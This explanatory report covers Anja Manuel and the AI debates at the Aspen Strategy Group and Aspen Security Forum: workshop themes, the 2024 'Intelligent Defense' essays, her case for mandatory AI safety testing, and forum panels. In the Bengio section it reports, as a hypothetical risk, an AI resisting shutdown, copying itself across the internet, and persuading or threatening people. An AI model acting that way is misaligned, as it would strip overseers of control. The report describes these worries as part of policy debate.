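# Anja Manuel and the AI debates at the Aspen Strategy Group and Aspen Security Forum

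## The two Aspen gatherings and the years they turned to AI

Anja Manuel is a lawyer and former US diplomat who runs two gatherings on national security. The Aspen Strategy Group, a policy programme of the nonprofit Aspen Institute, holds a closed Summer Workshop for its members and invited experts, usually in Aspen, Colorado. The group also presents the Aspen Security Forum, a public conference, each July. Participants at both have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) for years, and the whole July 2024 workshop was about it. Manuel was executive director by then, but there is little evidence that she chose the topic.

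### How the workshop and the forum work

The late Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, set up the group in 1984 with Brent Scowcroft, who had been President Ford's national security adviser, and William Perry, a Pentagon official under President Carter. The immediate reason, Nye (2022) recalled in *The Origins and Culture of the Aspen Strategy Group*, was that the Ford and Rockefeller foundations had announced they would stop financing a university consortium on arms control. A Rockefeller programme officer indicated that support might continue for something less academic, more bipartisan and closer to policy. The first meeting, in August 1984, dealt mostly with nuclear weapons: how vulnerable American missile silos were, whether to build the MX missile, and what to make of President Reagan's planned missile shield. Later meetings covered space weapons, the Gulf War, China and cyber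 threats.

The Aspen Strategy Group says its members now include former secretaries of state and defence, legislators, scholars, journalists and company executives. At the workshop, they meet with outside experts and serving officials for about three days. Journalists attend under the Chatham House rule, which lets them use what they hear but not name the speaker without permission. Nye thought the listening mattered more than anything the group published. He remembered one high official who changed his mind about the missile shield, and another, responsible for Afghanistan policy, who said a week at Aspen had taught him more than all his Pentagon briefings. These are an insider's anecdotes, and outsiders cannot check them because of the privacy that Nye valued.

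The group does publish some of the workshops' work. Bitounis and Price (2019) described the older routine in *Technology and National Security*, the book from the 2018 workshop. Authors wrote papers, brought them to Aspen for the others to challenge, and revised them, and the group then printed the result. The more recent collections appear online some months after the meeting and mix original essays with op-eds that participants have published elsewhere.

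The forum is meant for an audience. Officials from the United States and abroad, executives, academics and journalists meet for three and a half days, according to the Aspen Institute's *The New Battlefield; AI and the Future of Global Warfare* (2024). Attendees apply for a pass, and the group promised in its newsletter, *The Weekly Leaf*, to livestream every session in 2026. The forum began in 2010 and later merged with the Strategy Group. A shorter Washington version, the DC Edition, began in November 2021 and next meets on 9 December 2026. The July 2027 forum will move to Napa, California, because Aspen's airport will close for six months, as Mertz (2026) reported in *Aspen Security Forum will not return to Aspen in 2027*.

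### Manuel's post and the people she shares it with

Manuel knew Asia and technology policy before she ran anything at Aspen. She practised law at the firm WilmerHale, then worked at the State Department from 2005 to 2007, handling Asia policy as special assistant to Nicholas Burns, the under secretary for political affairs. She later founded a consultancy, now called Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, former national security adviser Stephen Hadley and former secretary of defence Robert Gates. It helps US companies in foreign markets. Her official biography, the Aspen Strategy Group's *Anja Manuel*, says she also lectured at Stanford from 2009 to 2019, teaching courses on US policy in Asia and on technology policy.

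Manuel's appointment as executive director dates from 22 December 2021, when Nicholas Burns stepped down to become ambassador to China. The Aspen Institute announced in *Nicholas Burns Stepping Down as Executive Director of the Aspen Strategy Group* (2021) that she would succeed him. She had been involved with Aspen since 2008 and had been the group's director since 2019. In 2018 "director" was the top staff post and Burns held it, but by July 2019 he was executive director and Manuel's post as director was below his. The agenda of the first Washington forum, the Aspen Security Forum's *ASF* (2021), still lists them under those titles seven weeks before the handover.

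Manuel runs the group with its co-chairs, Rice and Burns, and with Niamh King, who was deputy director from early 2020 and became director when Manuel moved up. Nye was co-chair alongside Rice for years, including the first years of Manuel's tenure. The co-chairs have taken an active part, at least in the past. Bitounis and Price thanked Nye and Rice for moderating the 2018 discussions. Manuel also has close ties to Rice and Burns outside Aspen. Burns was her superior in government while Rice was secretary of state, and Rice is her business partner. It would be hard for an outsider to tell which of them first proposed a given idea.

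### Nine years of subjects

Each workshop has one broad subject. The list below starts with the 2018 workshop, the last before Manuel held a post. It draws on the Aspen Strategy Group's *Summer Workshop* page and the group's accounts of individual years.

| Year | Subject of the workshop | Place of technology or AI | Manuel's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Technology and national security | Main subject, with AI prominent | Member |
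| 2019 | US-China relations | 5G mobile networks | Director from this year |
| 2020 | Race and democracy in the US, China, the world economy, foreign policy for 2021 | None in the group's summary | Director |
| 2021 | The state of democracy | Technology and misinformation | Director |
| 2022 | A new rules-based order | New technologies, among other topics | Executive director |
| 2023 | Rapid technological change and US strategy | Main subject | Executive director |
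| 2024 | National security in the age of AI | AI as the named subject | Executive director |
| 2025 | US-China competition | A session on technological rivalry | Executive director |
| 2026 | The Americas | None in the group's summary | Executive director |

Burns was head of the group when it met in 2021. According to the Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2021* (2021), more than 60 experts discussed the rise of authoritarian governments, China's competing model and the strains on American democracy, and technology came up mainly as a source of misinformation. Manuel's first workshop as executive director was in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia and China were the main topics, and participants also discussed NATO, nuclear weapons and the economic recovery from the pandemic. The Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2022* (2022) lists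 new technologies under the same heading as "emerging threats".

The Aspen Strategy Group turned to AI in 2023, as one technology among several. According to *ASG Summer Workshop 2023* (2023), that year's workshop was about what a defence strategy should look like when the tools of war change faster than planners can follow. Participants wrote about AI afterwards in the group's collection *Rapid Technological Change and Its Impact on U.S. National Security Strategy* (2023), which includes a piece on regulating powerful AI models and another on whether generative AI might disappoint. In 2025 there was less room for AI, which came under the technology session of a meeting that also covered Taiwan, the military balance and China's internal politics, according to *ASG Summer Workshop 2025* (2025). For 2026, the group quotes Manuel on trade, supply chains, energy, migration and drugs.

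### The 2024 workshop

The AI meeting, the group's fortieth annual workshop, ran from 19 to 22 July 2024 and drew over fifty members and invited experts. Session topics included the infrastructure and energy supply that AI needs, the changing threat landscape, priorities for defence buying and the implications of unmanned weapons (Aspen Strategy Group, *ASG Summer Workshop 2024*, 2024). In her introduction to the group's collection *Intelligent Defense* (2024), Manuel wrote that the common question was how the United States, with China, Russia and Iran as competitors, could use AI to advance its interests while working with allies to limit the worst risks.

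Outsiders know what the participants thought of this only through the few who wrote about it. The fullest short account is a column by Nye, which ran in the Oman Observer as *Artificial intelligence and national security*. The benefits he listed were sorting intelligence data, early warning, logistics and checking computer code for weaknesses. The risks were autonomous weapons, programming errors and hostile AI systems that weaken cybersecurity. Most of the experts at Aspen thought China was a year or two behind the United States, held back by its lack of advanced chips. Few expected much from arms control for AI.

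The Pentagon has long wanted a human "in the loop", meaning that a person decides before a weapon fires. Nye pointed out that defending against incoming missiles leaves no time for that, and that Ukrainian forces were already programming devices to make the final decision on their own because Russia jams their signals. He preferred a human "on the loop", meaning that people write tight limits on what the weapon can do into its code beforehand. He also feared that a terrorist with a laboratory could use AI to develop a contagious virus. His main conclusion was that governments had to move faster.

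Graham Allison, another Harvard scholar and longtime member, left with 50 pages of notes and a less settled view. He wrote in *The National Insecurity of AI* that no one knew how likely the gravest dangers were, whether AI-assisted bioweapons or a machine intelligence that threatened human survival, or what to do about them. This complicates Nye's conclusion, since a government can speed up its decisions without knowing which ones to make. Both men looked to the early nuclear age for guidance, which is perhaps unsurprising given that the group's early work concerned missile silos, though Nye conceded that the two technologies differ in obvious ways.

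### Whether Manuel brought AI in

The 2018 workshop is the main reason to doubt it. Burns was director that August, and Manuel was one of 41 ordinary members named in the book. The Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2018* (2018) records that the discussions covered AI, machine learning, quantum computing and competition with China over AI. Two of the book's ten chapters had artificial intelligence in their titles. Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI lab Anthropic, wrote one of them.

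Much of the 2024 agenda had already come up at the earlier meeting. In their introduction to the 2018 book, Nye, Rice and Burns complained that less than 1 percent of the US defence budget went to science and technology research. They wanted the Pentagon to buy commercial technology faster, and they debated how far a human should stay in the loop. They also reported that some participants argued for replacing large crewed systems with many small, expendable and largely autonomous ones. The columnist David Ignatius, a member, came away with a similar worry. In *China mastering cyber tech while we build carriers* (2018), he wondered whether the Pentagon would still be launching vulnerable aircraft carriers in 2048. The 2024 session on energy and infrastructure looks newer, since it has no counterpart among the recommendations that the three leaders drew from the earlier meeting.

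The public forum also took up AI early, with a July 2018 panel on AI, drones and quantum computing. The speakers came from Amazon Web Services, Congress and the intelligence agencies' research arm (SecurityInfoWatch, *Experts discuss the impact of emerging technologies at the Aspen Security Summit*, 2018). AI was on the agenda again a year later, according to *Tenth annual Aspen Security Forum*, Van Dam's (2019) coverage for the Defense Intelligence Agency.

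Nobody has said publicly who picks the workshop's subject. Nye explained how the founders chose the first co-chairs and members, but not how the group settles on a theme. The group does not name a person or committee responsible for this in its descriptions of the workshops either.

Similar wording connects Manuel to the choice of theme. In her July 2023 welcome letter for the Aspen Security Forum (2023), she wrote that great power conflict was back and that technology was changing faster than "we can digest". The group described that month's closed workshop in almost the same sentence. In 2024, the group's summary of the AI workshop and Manuel's statement on the collection shared several lines, including one that national security was at "an inflection point". She may have written these passages, or a colleague may have drafted them for both uses. Either way, she presented the theme as her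 own, which is some evidence that she helped choose it but does not prove that she proposed it.

The number of workshops on the subject is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Two of the five workshops since Manuel took over had technology or AI as their main subject, compared with one of the six from 2016 to 2021. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, within her first year, and a national security group under almost any director would probably have turned to AI soon afterwards.

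### One year in nine

AI was the named subject only once, and the group moved on the next summer. There is a decent case for changing subjects. Most members had built their careers on Europe, Asia and the Middle East, according to the 2026 workshop's history lecture, which the Belfer Center published as *The 3 R's of America's Home Hemisphere* (2026). If such a group kept to its habits, it might never discuss Latin America. A new subject also brings in new experts, and members who have not yet taken a public position on it may find it easier to change their minds, which Nye regarded as the mark of a successful meeting.

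AI suits this rhythm badly because the facts change so quickly. The estimate that China was a year or two behind applied to mid-2024, and a group would want to put Allison's two unknowns to the same people again a year later. The 2025 session on technological rivalry offered a partial chance to do this, though within a meeting about China. The forum can partly make up for the loss because it meets every year and can keep AI on its programme. But it cannot easily get experts to admit how much they do not know, which is what Allison valued most about the closed room.

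## Turning closed workshops into published papers on AI

The Aspen Strategy Group said in 2023 that its workshop collections include op-eds as well as original essays because pieces in outside outlets reach a broader audience. However, a newspaper column has room for one argument and little of the evidence behind it, while one original paper from 2024 has more than 30 footnotes.

In October 2024 the Aspen Institute thanked seven authors for contributing to that year's collection and another seven for publishing elsewhere after the meeting. The division was not strict, as the institute counted Senator Chris Coons as a contributor even though the Aspen Strategy Group's newsletter had already pointed readers to his U.S. News article on deepfakes. The group also adds to the collections after release. An early version of the 2024 page has 14 pieces, and the current one has 15.

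A note below the 2024 contents list says that all opinions are the authors' own and that the collection does not represent the views of every participant, the group or the institute. Seventeen people wrote for it, a minority of those who attended. The papers therefore don't show what the workshop as a whole concluded.

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 collection names an editor, though the book from the 2018 workshop did. Manuel signed the 2024 introduction as executive director, while the 2023 introduction is unsigned. She also supplied the quotation for the 2024 press release and discussed the papers on *Navigating National Security in the age of AI*, a podcast from the think tank CSIS. She was therefore the collection's spokesperson and one of its authors, but this doesn't show that she commissioned or edited the other papers.

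### The 2023 collection

The 2023 collection has six original essays, and none has AI in its title. They cover public diplomacy, undersea warfare, allies in the Indo-Pacific, arms control, maritime Asia and the promise of technology in general. AI appears in the eight related pieces. In the Washington Post on 16 August 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, proposed what he called a simple way to regulate powerful AI models. Four days earlier, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, had asked whether generative AI might be a dud.

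These two pieces are less opposed than they may look. There is less reason to regulate a technology that disappoints, but Marcus also wanted the government to check models before release. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* (2026), he recalled that the Senate had seemed receptive to the idea in 2023 and that nothing then happened. People in the group's circle were therefore already arguing for rules on powerful models a year before Manuel published her case.

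### Who wrote "Intelligent Defense"

The Aspen Strategy Group released *Intelligent Defense* on 16 October 2024. The table sorts its 15 pieces by what their authors were best known for at the time.

| Background | Pieces | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials and officers | 7 | Allison, Esper, Ewbank, Manuel, Nye, Petraeus (with Yakulis), Poneman |
| Journalists | 2 | Ignatius, Kristof |
| AI researchers | 1 | Bengio |
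| AI companies | 1 | Walker |
| Serving Pentagon officials | 1 | Beck and Plumb |
| Serving legislators | 1 | Coons |
| Technology investors | 1 | Bowsher |
| Both journalism and government | 1 | O'Connor |

Some of these placements are debatable, since Nye and Allison were professors as well as former Pentagon officials, and Walker was once a federal prosecutor. However they are classified, people from the security world wrote most of the collection, and only two pieces came from people who worked on AI or for a company that builds it. The subjects reflect this. Judging by their titles, about a third of the pieces are about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies can use new technology or adopt it faster. A handful of the others cover the disagreement over how dangerous AI might become and what governments should do about it.

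### Bengio and Walker on what to fear

Yoshua Bengio is a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. His paper *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024) is mainly about systems that did not yet exist. He thought companies might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of mental skills, within a few years or a decade, and could then go further by automating AI research itself. Training a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which the company can then use to run many copies of it at once. Bengio compared these copies to hundreds of thousands of automated workers. With their help, he thought, the step from AGI to an AI far beyond human ability might take between a few months and a few years.

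He worried that hostile states or terrorists could use such systems to build weapons, and that personalised persuasion could corrupt elections. He also worried that whoever controlled the first superhuman AI might gain enough power to override courts, rivals and other states, and that people might lose control of the AI altogether. He argued that a system can achieve almost any long-term goal more reliably if it keeps running, so a capable AI might resist being switched off even if nobody had told it to protect itself. It could copy itself across the internet, or persuade and threaten people. If robots could eventually do everything it needed humans for, it might have reason to get rid of people.

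The evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others. On weapons, Bengio could point to an existing product, OpenAI's o1 model, which the company had just rated "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the highest rating at which its own policy allowed release. On loss of control, he relied more on theory and on a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but not that their estimates are accurate, and Allison doubted that anyone knew the odds.

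Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, worried mostly about moving too slowly. Walker (2024), in *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, called for the urgency of the 1960s space race and argued that AI could give defenders the advantage over hackers, for example by finding weaknesses in software and analysing malicious code. He asked for no subsidies, but he wanted rules that were consistent between democracies, proportionate to risk, and applied to what AI systems produce rather than to the computer science. Bank regulators would handle AI in banking and drug regulators would handle it in medicine, with no single AI regulator. A centre of expertise at an agency like the National Institute of Standards and Technology would advise them.

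Parts of this plan would suit Google. Walker wanted copyright rules that let companies train on publicly available material unless a website opts out. He also wanted the law to judge model developers on whether their processes were reasonable, and to hold the businesses and people who use a model responsible for misuse they control. That is no reason to dismiss the plan, since a banking regulator probably understands lending better than a new AI agency would. But the plan is weakest against the dangers Bengio had in mind. If a model helped someone make a contagious virus, it is unclear which sector's regulator would be responsible, and stepping in after the harm would be too late.

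They disagree most about racing. Walker wrote that competitors were "hot on our heels" and concluded that the United States should hurry. Bengio called this "a race where everyone could lose" and thought that hurrying to reach AGI before an adversary could make the threats to democracy and human control much worse, even if it reduced the threat from that adversary.

### Allison, Ignatius and the nuclear comparison

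Allison reported that the American national security community was almost unanimous that the United States must stay ahead in AI, which puts Bengio's warning in the minority. But Allison did not think leading ruled out talking to China. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies but still cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. When American engineers developed electronic locks that prevented anyone from using the weapons without the president's authorisation, Washington had an interest in Moscow having similar locks. Allison noted that President Kennedy had predicted 25 to 30 nuclear states by the 1970s, and that there are nine today.

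Allison's history gives a reason why rivals might want an agreement. Bengio wanted treaties too, but he noted that nuclear agreements depended on ways to check compliance, and that no reliable way to do this exists for AI. To help rivals trust an agreement, he suggested building checks into the advanced chips that AI needs, because only a few companies can make them.

The nuclear comparison is less helpful for deciding who should build AI. Allison pointed out that governments invented nuclear weapons and owned them from the start, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and employ most of the people who understand them. He called proposals to nationalise these companies "sheer fantasy", given how little Americans trust their government. He also predicted that, without a major catastrophe, Washington would be no more successful at limiting AI over the next decade than it had been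 with social media.

Ignatius looked for a middle way in *No Manhattan Project for AI, but Maybe a Los Alamos*. The Manhattan Project was the government's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, and Los Alamos was the laboratory where its scientists designed the weapon. The title therefore rejects a state takeover but leaves room for a place where the government and leading scientists work together. Bengio described something similar, in which companies would do most frontier work under a secure government umbrella and sell the safe products that result. He cited a Washington Post opinion piece from September 2024 for this, quite possibly Ignatius's own column.

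Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, thought the government already had the right institution in the Energy Department. Poneman (2024), in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, proposed a large role for the department, which had just launched an AI initiative championed by a former director of Los Alamos. He treated the Manhattan Project as an early public-private partnership, so he and Ignatius drew different lessons from it, but their recommendations were fairly similar. Manuel's subject was what should happen when a private company is about to release a dangerous model, a question that neither a laboratory nor a partnership settles.

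### Manuel's case for mandatory testing

Manuel published her essay *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI* (2024) in the Financial Times between the July workshop and the October collection. She began by noting that drugs have saved millions of lives, but that unsafe ones sold by charlatans killed many thousands of people in the 19th century. The United States and European countries gradually responded with safety laws and agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so that the benefits would outweigh the harms.

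She then applied this to AI, saying that large language models such as GPT-4 were making science, education and film-making easier but could also create severe risks to national security. Nobody may sell a new drug without thorough testing, she argued, so AI should not be an exception. She conceded that an FDA for AI "may be a blunt metaphor", a point she credited to the AI Now Institute, a research group. But she concluded that governments should make safety testing compulsory.

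Regulating AI's interview with Manuel, *Crafting Effective AI Policies for National Security With Insights From Anja Manuel*, covered cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and biotechnology, among other risks. Some of these are easier to test for than others. Testers can ask a model for help with a virus or a hacking tool before anyone else has access to the model. Testing the model alone would reveal less about the danger of an autonomous weapon, which depends much more on what an army connects the model to and what orders it gives.

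"Limited" in her title means that only the largest models would need testing. This exempts start-ups with small products and puts the cost on companies that can afford it. But size is only a rough guide to danger. As developers learn to get more out of less computing power, models below the threshold may later match what larger ones could do before.

The argument for mandatory testing follows from the drug comparison. The charlatans would not have volunteered for tests, and an AI lab that is behind its competitors has a reason to skip them or cut them short. Compulsory testing also applies to careful and careless companies alike, so a careful one does not lose time by being honest.

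The comparison with drugs is less clear about who would do the testing. Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, and the FDA reviews the results. Its power comes from being able to refuse approval. For AI, the United States had already set up a government body that could examine models itself. An early staff member recalled on a Lawfare podcast that the government decided to create the US AI Safety Institute in October 2023 and established it the following February, with testing before release as part of its mandate. Whoever runs the tests, a compulsory test only produces information unless it comes with the power to block the release of a model that fails, which would make it close to a licence.

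### Cost, weak tests and large companies

Opponents of an FDA for AI usually start with the cost. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal advocacy group, describes drug approval as expensive, slow and centralised, and adds that even clinical trials cannot prove a drug safe for every patient. Manuel's general answer, in the 2024 press release, was that the collection's authors had shown it was possible "to both innovate and regulate responsibly". This is generous to the collection, since Walker's idea of responsible regulation has no central regulator and Allison doubted that Washington could restrain the industry at all. A better answer is that testing would be limited to the largest models, and a few weeks of it is a small burden on a company that has spent months training one. The objection would be much stronger if approval took years, as it often does for drugs.

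The objection that the tests themselves are not good enough is harder to answer. A few months before Manuel's essay, Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, reported that governments and companies were relying on tests that were far from ready. Two years later, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised the same problem about a proposed framework for governing frontier AI. It wrote that testers had no agreed way to measure whether a model could improve itself, escape human control or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The proposal also did not define "severe risk", though several of its legal duties depended on the term. AI testers often have no measure equivalent to the number of patients who recover in a drug trial.

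In her podcast interview, Manuel discussed the need to establish standards for AI in national security. That is sensible if testing and standards can develop together, as Britain's experience suggests they can. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* (2026), the UK's institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. So even imperfect tests can catch serious faults. But the institute got access through agreements with the companies, so its success also weakens the case for compelling them to grant it.

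Some critics fear that safety rules would strengthen the largest companies. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the AI education group fast.ai, argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be misused. It argued that regulators who demand such guarantees will restrict who can have the full model. The established companies would then keep the most powerful versions for themselves and know more than the governments overseeing them.

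This applies less to Manuel's proposal. A duty to test does not by itself stop a company from sharing its model, and most small competitors are exempt because the duty covers only the largest models. Testing by a government body would also narrow the knowledge gap that the fast.ai critique describes. The risk returns if officials block any model that might be misused, since a company can't control what people do with a model it publishes for anyone to download.

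Large companies can also gain influence by helping to write the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that, under the framework it reviewed, the government would develop its methods with the companies it was measuring. Manuel's interview covered collaboration between government and business. Some collaboration is unavoidable because the companies know their models best, but it would be safer if officials kept the final say over what counts as a pass.

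### What became of the idea

Support for compulsory testing soon came from inside the industry. In November 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a meeting of safety experts that compulsory testing would be necessary within the next year or so, with rules flexible enough for a fast-changing technology (Miller, 2024, *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says*). There is no sign that he got the idea from Manuel.

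The deadline passed without a law. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Washington showed little interest in new rules until 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about AI hacking. According to Marcus, the White House came to accept some testing before release because of Mythos. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

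Third Way's *Check Before Launch* (2026) makes much the same argument as Manuel did, including the comparison with medicines. The think tank wants compulsory vetting of the most powerful models and considers the centre's $15 million budget too small for systematic work. According to the summary of a 2026 Lawfare podcast, a mandatory system would probably need Congress to act, because the executive branch has no clear legal authority to impose one. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed that companies begin by voluntarily submitting their models to a standards body. Marcus welcomed this but still wants testing to be compulsory, independent and open to public view.

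In the 2024 collection, Allison predicted that Washington would have little success in limiting AI unless there was a catastrophe. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government had more power over releases than he thought. But it used that power without the compulsory tests Manuel had asked for, so companies still have no fixed standard to meet in advance.

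## Who speaks about AI at the public forum

Manuel signs a welcome letter to the forum's guests each June, and she has mentioned AI in each of the last three. For the Aspen Security Forum (2024), she wrote that AI and other technologies often advance faster than law and policy. Two of the eight questions she set for that meeting were about AI. She asked how democracies and companies could protect elections from malicious AI-made content, and how to use AI in cyber defence and advanced weapons while limiting "the risks of an AI arms race".

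Manuel's letter for the Aspen Security Forum (2025) mentioned AI in only half a sentence, about societies racing to come to terms with it, though she also warned against assuming that technology would always serve people. A year later she listed AI first among the forces upsetting the world, ahead of the wars in the Middle East and Europe. She told guests of the Aspen Security Forum (2026) that AI was a helpful tool but also a threat to national security, and that laws and governments were straining to keep up. Neither of the letters she wrote after her Financial Times essay mentions her proposal for compulsory testing.

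### How much of the programme is about AI

The main stage had one AI session in 2023, the Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which lasted about 40 minutes. The table lists later main-stage sessions with AI in their titles. The times come from each year's agenda, most recently the Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026).

| Year | Session | Minutes | Speakers | Moderator |
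|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI | 30 | Condoleezza Rice; Teresa Hutson, Microsoft; Anna Makanju, OpenAI | Alex Ward, Politico |
| 2025 | Cracking the Code: AI and National Security | 45 | Charlie Dent, Aspen Institute; Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic; Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI | Kaitlan Collins, CNN |
| 2025 | Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era | 30 | David Petraeus, KKR; Anja Manuel; Kent Walker, Google | Mary Louise Kelly, NPR |
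| 2026 | What's Next: How AI Is Impacting Safety and National Security | 45 | David van Weel, Dutch justice minister; Anne Neuberger, a16z; Robin Colwell, Intel; Amber Miller, Hewlett Foundation | Mary Louise Kelly, NPR |
| 2026 | Agents of Change: AI Diffusion, Digital Sovereignty, and Security | 30 | Timothy Haugh, former head of the National Security Agency; Talal Al Kaissi, G42 | David Sanger, New York Times |

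These sessions took up about 3 percent of roughly 18 hours of main-stage discussion in 2024, and about 7 percent in both 2025 and 2026. The increase came the summer after the closed workshop on AI, but the workshop may not be the cause, since interest in AI was growing almost everywhere by then. The forum warns that its agendas can change, but its transcripts and recaps show the same speakers as the agendas for all five sessions.

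Counting session titles misses some of the discussion of AI. Ward recalled on stage in 2024 that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had told the forum's China panel that America's lead in AI was widening. The Aspen Security Forum's *2026 ASF* (2026), a set of daily recaps, reports that a 2026 session on industry with two senators covered AI data centres.

### The people the labs send

From 2024 to 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent people who deal with governments or security, and never put a chief executive or a researcher on the main stage. Makanju was OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, and Mulligan worked for OpenAI for Government. Walker, who runs global affairs at Google, spoke each year from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic's first speaker in these years was Jason Clinton, its chief information security officer, who spoke at a breakfast in 2024. Chhabra, its head of national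 security, spoke in 2025 and 2026.

Some speakers had recently worked in government. Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025 and led the development of export controls, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Mulligan said that when she joined OpenAI, perhaps only Makanju had any background in national security. People with this background know what worries officials, so they are a sensible choice for this audience, but they are less able to explain how the models behave or why they fail.

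Company speakers sometimes ask for regulation. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024), Hutson said Microsoft had called for regulation, though not by 50 separate states, and wanted a ban on using AI to make fake pornography of real people. Makanju was enthusiastic about the US AI Safety Institute. She complained that much of the debate was "vibes based" because nobody had agreed on what catastrophic risk meant or how to measure it.

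Rice, the forum's co-chair, was the most wary of regulation. She wanted the United States to "run fast, run hard", and she feared that officials would regulate what they did not understand. She argued that a democracy should win the race because journalists, whistleblowers and congressional hearings would expose the technology's faults, which would not happen in Beijing. This assumes that exposure comes early enough to help, which it might not if a model had helped someone make a virus. But Rice did not want to leave everything to the market. She said that no university could match Microsoft's computing power and that the country needed to find ways to bring such power to researchers outside industry.

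### "Cracking the Code"

The 2025 panel with Chhabra and Mulligan is the fullest public record of what AI labs have told a forum audience. Both speakers worried most that American agencies would adopt AI too slowly. That day, OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks such as looking up the people a user is about to meet. According to the transcript in the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), Mulligan hoped such agents would finally persuade security agencies to use AI more. Chhabra said the United States could have the best and most widely used models and still face a strategic surprise if its own agencies were slow to use them.

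The remark most relevant to Manuel's proposal came from Mulligan, who said the government needed to be able to look "under the hood" of the newest models before companies released them. At the time this happened only occasionally, when people like her and Chhabra told their companies they ought to talk to the national security community. Mulligan wanted to make it routine but did not ask for a law. The voluntary framework of June 2026 is close to what she described, but it lacks the compulsory tests Manuel wanted.

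Mulligan also welcomed the change in mood since she started at OpenAI about a year and a half earlier. Nearly every conversation then was about risk, she said, and now people were also asking what would happen if they missed the opportunities. The risk that worried her most was "keeping on doing things the same way". That is a fair complaint about Pentagon bookkeeping, which had just come up, but it is strange to rank it above the loss of control or the engineered viruses that others in the Aspen circle had written about.

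She was more cautious about military uses. She said models needed more testing before soldiers relied on them in combat, and she would rather begin with military healthcare. She said OpenAI was not in the business of mass surveillance or of taking people out of critical decisions "right now", but she would not predict the future. Chhabra believed the labs and the Pentagon had not thought enough about how agents might fight, including teams of agents in cyberspace, and would need to work it out sooner than people expected.

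Both companies had a stake in this because they and Google had just won Pentagon contracts. The contracts were unusual because the government had not fixed its requirements, and the companies would help it discover what AI could do. Chhabra and Mulligan praised this approach. They may well be right, since officials cannot specify something they do not yet understand. But suppliers then help define the demand for their own products, and nobody from the Pentagon was on stage to give the customer's view.

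Dent, a former Republican congressman, had recently hosted 22 members of Congress for a four-day conference on AI. He suggested a commission like the one set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but one that would report before a disaster. He thought the parties could still agree because they had not yet taken fixed positions.

The hardest questions came from the audience. Emma Belcher, president of Ploughshares, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, asked about studies in which AI-driven war games ended in nuclear use unusually often. Mulligan did not know the studies, but replied that OpenAI had hosted a war game at Aspen just before the forum and that it had not ended in nuclear use. One game is very little evidence against several studies, and a researcher might have been able to explain why models escalate.

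Another guest asked who decides which values a model has. Mulligan answered that the companies do, without any real regulation or oversight. OpenAI publishes the rules it trains its models to follow, and she wanted people to argue about them. Chhabra agreed that companies should be open about their training, and thought it was acceptable for models to differ as long as customers know what they are getting. When asked about AI's effects on children, he said the question was beyond his expertise. He turned instead to the effects on jobs, which he thought companies discussed too often behind closed doors, a fair criticism but an awkward one to make to hosts who run a closed workshop.

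### The Pentagon's withdrawal

On 14 July 2025, three days before that panel and one day before the forum was due to open, the Pentagon withdrew its speakers. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Defense News that the organisers' values "do not align with the values of the DOD". According to Axios' *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum*, another spokesperson, Kingsley Wilson, accused the forum of promoting "the evil of globalism" and objected to its invitations to former officials, whom she blamed for chaos abroad.

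Defense News named nine people who had been due to speak, including the heads of two intelligence agencies and Doug Beck, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. They were supposed to discuss AI and national security, among other topics. The panel "Cracking the Code" has that phrase as its subtitle, so it may have lost a Pentagon speaker.

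The Aspen Security Forum replied that it had invited senior Trump administration officials, including several at cabinet level, and that the invitations remained open. It described itself as a platform for "informed, non-partisan debate". The programme gives this some support, since at least four former officials from Trump's first administration were due to speak that week and his serving envoy for hostages stayed on the agenda. But former officials cannot explain or defend current policy.

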